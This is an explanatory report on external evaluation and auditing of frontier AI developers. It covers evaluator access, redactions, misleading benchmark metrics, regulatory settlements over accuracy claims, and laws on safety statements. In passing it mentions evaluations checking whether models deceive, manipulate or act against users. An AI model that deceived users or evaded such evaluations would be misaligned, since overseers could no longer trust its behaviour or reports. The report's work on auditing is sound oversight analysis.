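METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without such disclosures, readers may assume that an evaluator approved something it was unable to check.

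The terms in the table for Anthropic apply only to METR. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot program as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners.

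By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of the assessment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo had planned to study training, testing and the use of models inside OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models act against users. The agreement would settle the dispute about scope, but the public has seen only the two sides' descriptions of it.

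### Which substitutions each kind of access can expose

The table shows what an evaluator could find with different kinds of access.

| What the evaluator has | What it can expose | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | Unequal numbers of attempts or different settings, by testing both models the same way | Test runs that the developer never published |
| The developer's private report and scores | A public claim that differs from the private estimate | A score that the developer's own records mislabel |
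| Raw answers, logs and staff interviews | Miscounted answers, or a best run picked after the fact | Anything the developer withholds |
| The developer's internal tests | A test named after one behaviour that measures another | Errors made later, when someone summarises the result |

METR's pre-release evaluations mostly use the first two kinds. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. If one of those scores had been a best-of-ten result that Anthropic recorded as a single attempt, METR would probably have repeated the mistake.

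The company also reviews the summaries of these evaluations. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) explains that it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers can't see what changed between the two versions. METR's separate reviews of risk reports come with a statement about redactions.

Transluce has the fourth kind of access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Suppose a test called "deception rate" counts only the lies that a model later admits. The score could be calculated and copied correctly and still mislead readers who rely on the test's name.

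Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should be able to define their own metrics instead of only validating the ones a company has chosen. They also warn against judging a whole company from one component, which would be a risk if Apollo's access is as narrow as Meinke claims. Some of the coauthors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits, but the argument about metrics doesn't depend on who does the auditing.

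### Two settlements over accuracy claims

Evaluators can publicly report an error, but regulators can order a company to stop making a claim. Two American cases involved accuracy figures for products with much narrower uses than the models discussed so far.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that uses AI to summarise patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement after an investigation found that the company's accuracy metrics were "likely inaccurate". The announcement didn't give a corrected rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing.

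The advertised rate means little without definitions of a "severe" hallucination and of the units being counted. If the units were sentences and a typical summary had 20 of them, the rate would allow one severe error in every 5,000 summaries. Even if a test found no severe errors, it would have to cover about 300,000 independent cases to give 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000.

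Under the settlement, when Pieces uses a metric to advertise its generative AI products, it must either explain what the metric means and how it was calculated or have an independent auditor substantiate the product's performance. It must also avoid misleading statements about accuracy and tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses. The settlement lasts five years and includes no fine.

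Workado, an Arizona company, advertised a tool that detects AI-written text as 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed an order against the company in April 2025 and finalized it in August. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%, barely better than a coin toss. The FTC also alleged that the tool's model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, although Workado had said the tool covered a much wider range of text.

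A detector can do well on student essays and badly on blog posts, so an accuracy claim should include the kind of text tested. Quoting a score for essays as the score for all text would be a metric substitution, but the FTC did not need to show where Workado's 98% figure came from, because the company lacked adequate evidence for the claim.

The FTC order bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless the claims aren't misleading and competent and reliable evidence supports them. The company must keep that evidence, notify customers and send the FTC compliance reports. The order doesn't specifically require it to define its metrics.

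Each remedy would catch errors that the other might miss. A duty to define metrics would expose an F1 score advertised as precision, if someone read the definition. It might not stop a company from comparing its own best-of-64 score with a rival's single-attempt score, if the company defined both correctly. A ban on misleading claims could cover that comparison, but a regulator would first have to notice it. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the original claims were false.

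### Legal duties on safety statements

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. As enacted, it forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. It also forbids the largest developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their own safety frameworks.

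The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangers. A misleading score on a mathematics contest would therefore probably fall outside this rule, but the rule could cover a single-attempt score on a test of weapons knowledge that is presented as the most a model can do.

SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A number mistakenly copied from the wrong column might qualify, though a company that kept repeating it after a correction would have a weaker case. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to the largest developers and can't exceed $1 million per violation.

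Those developers must also report to what extent outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but the law doesn't require an audit. It lets them redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, as long as they describe the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years. Investigators could later compare a public claim with that text. METR's guide for laboratory staff also covers frontier-developer laws in New York and Illinois.

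Securities law adds duties for companies that sell shares to the public. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits false statements about facts that matter to investors, as well as half-truths, which omit something needed to keep a statement from misleading. In 2024, the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that saying nothing at all doesn't violate this part of the rule. A company might therefore lawfully publish no score, but risk liability if it presented a best-of-64 score as the result of one attempt.

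Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must show that the company intended to deceive or was at least reckless. Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter because it lets investors sue a company over a materially misleading registration statement without proving intent. Anthropic's statement about its acceleration threshold appeared in an amendment to a registration statement, so even an honest metric substitution there could make the company liable if it was important to investors.

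### Independence, redaction and capacity

The White House wants the largest developers to have outside auditors. According to a Reuters report of December 3, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire them and to form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to check its own work, are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September.

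The timing is awkward because the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due. How well the audits catch metric substitution will depend on whether anyone has to trace published scores back to their tests. An audit that confirmed only that a company has a safety team and follows its procedures could miss a mislabelled score.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who funds it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of research speed, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it reviews. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry.

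An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests for data, although Brinsa notes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. In that study, METR worked from records and interviews and never tested the unreleased models. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, but METR's reviews don't seem especially so. METR publicly disputed a survey result, called the evidence in one report inadequate and criticised the wording of another.

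Redaction is a bigger obstacle for readers. METR's earlier four-company study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. But in the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories move faster. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

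McCandlish's argument is stronger for figures on computing power or training methods, which could well help a competitor, than for the definition of a speed-up, the period it covers and the models it includes. Evaluators also have to protect the information they see. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, but believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information.

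The last constraint is capacity. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR has six people at Anthropic, and its study of research speed took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. Repeating that study at all six companies in the White House agreement would take one person about 165 weeks, or more than three years. Brundage and colleagues warn that the supply of auditors must grow quickly without losing quality. They describe four levels of audit, the highest of which would rule out significant deception by the company. The top two are not yet feasible, so every auditor still has to trust some of what the company provides.
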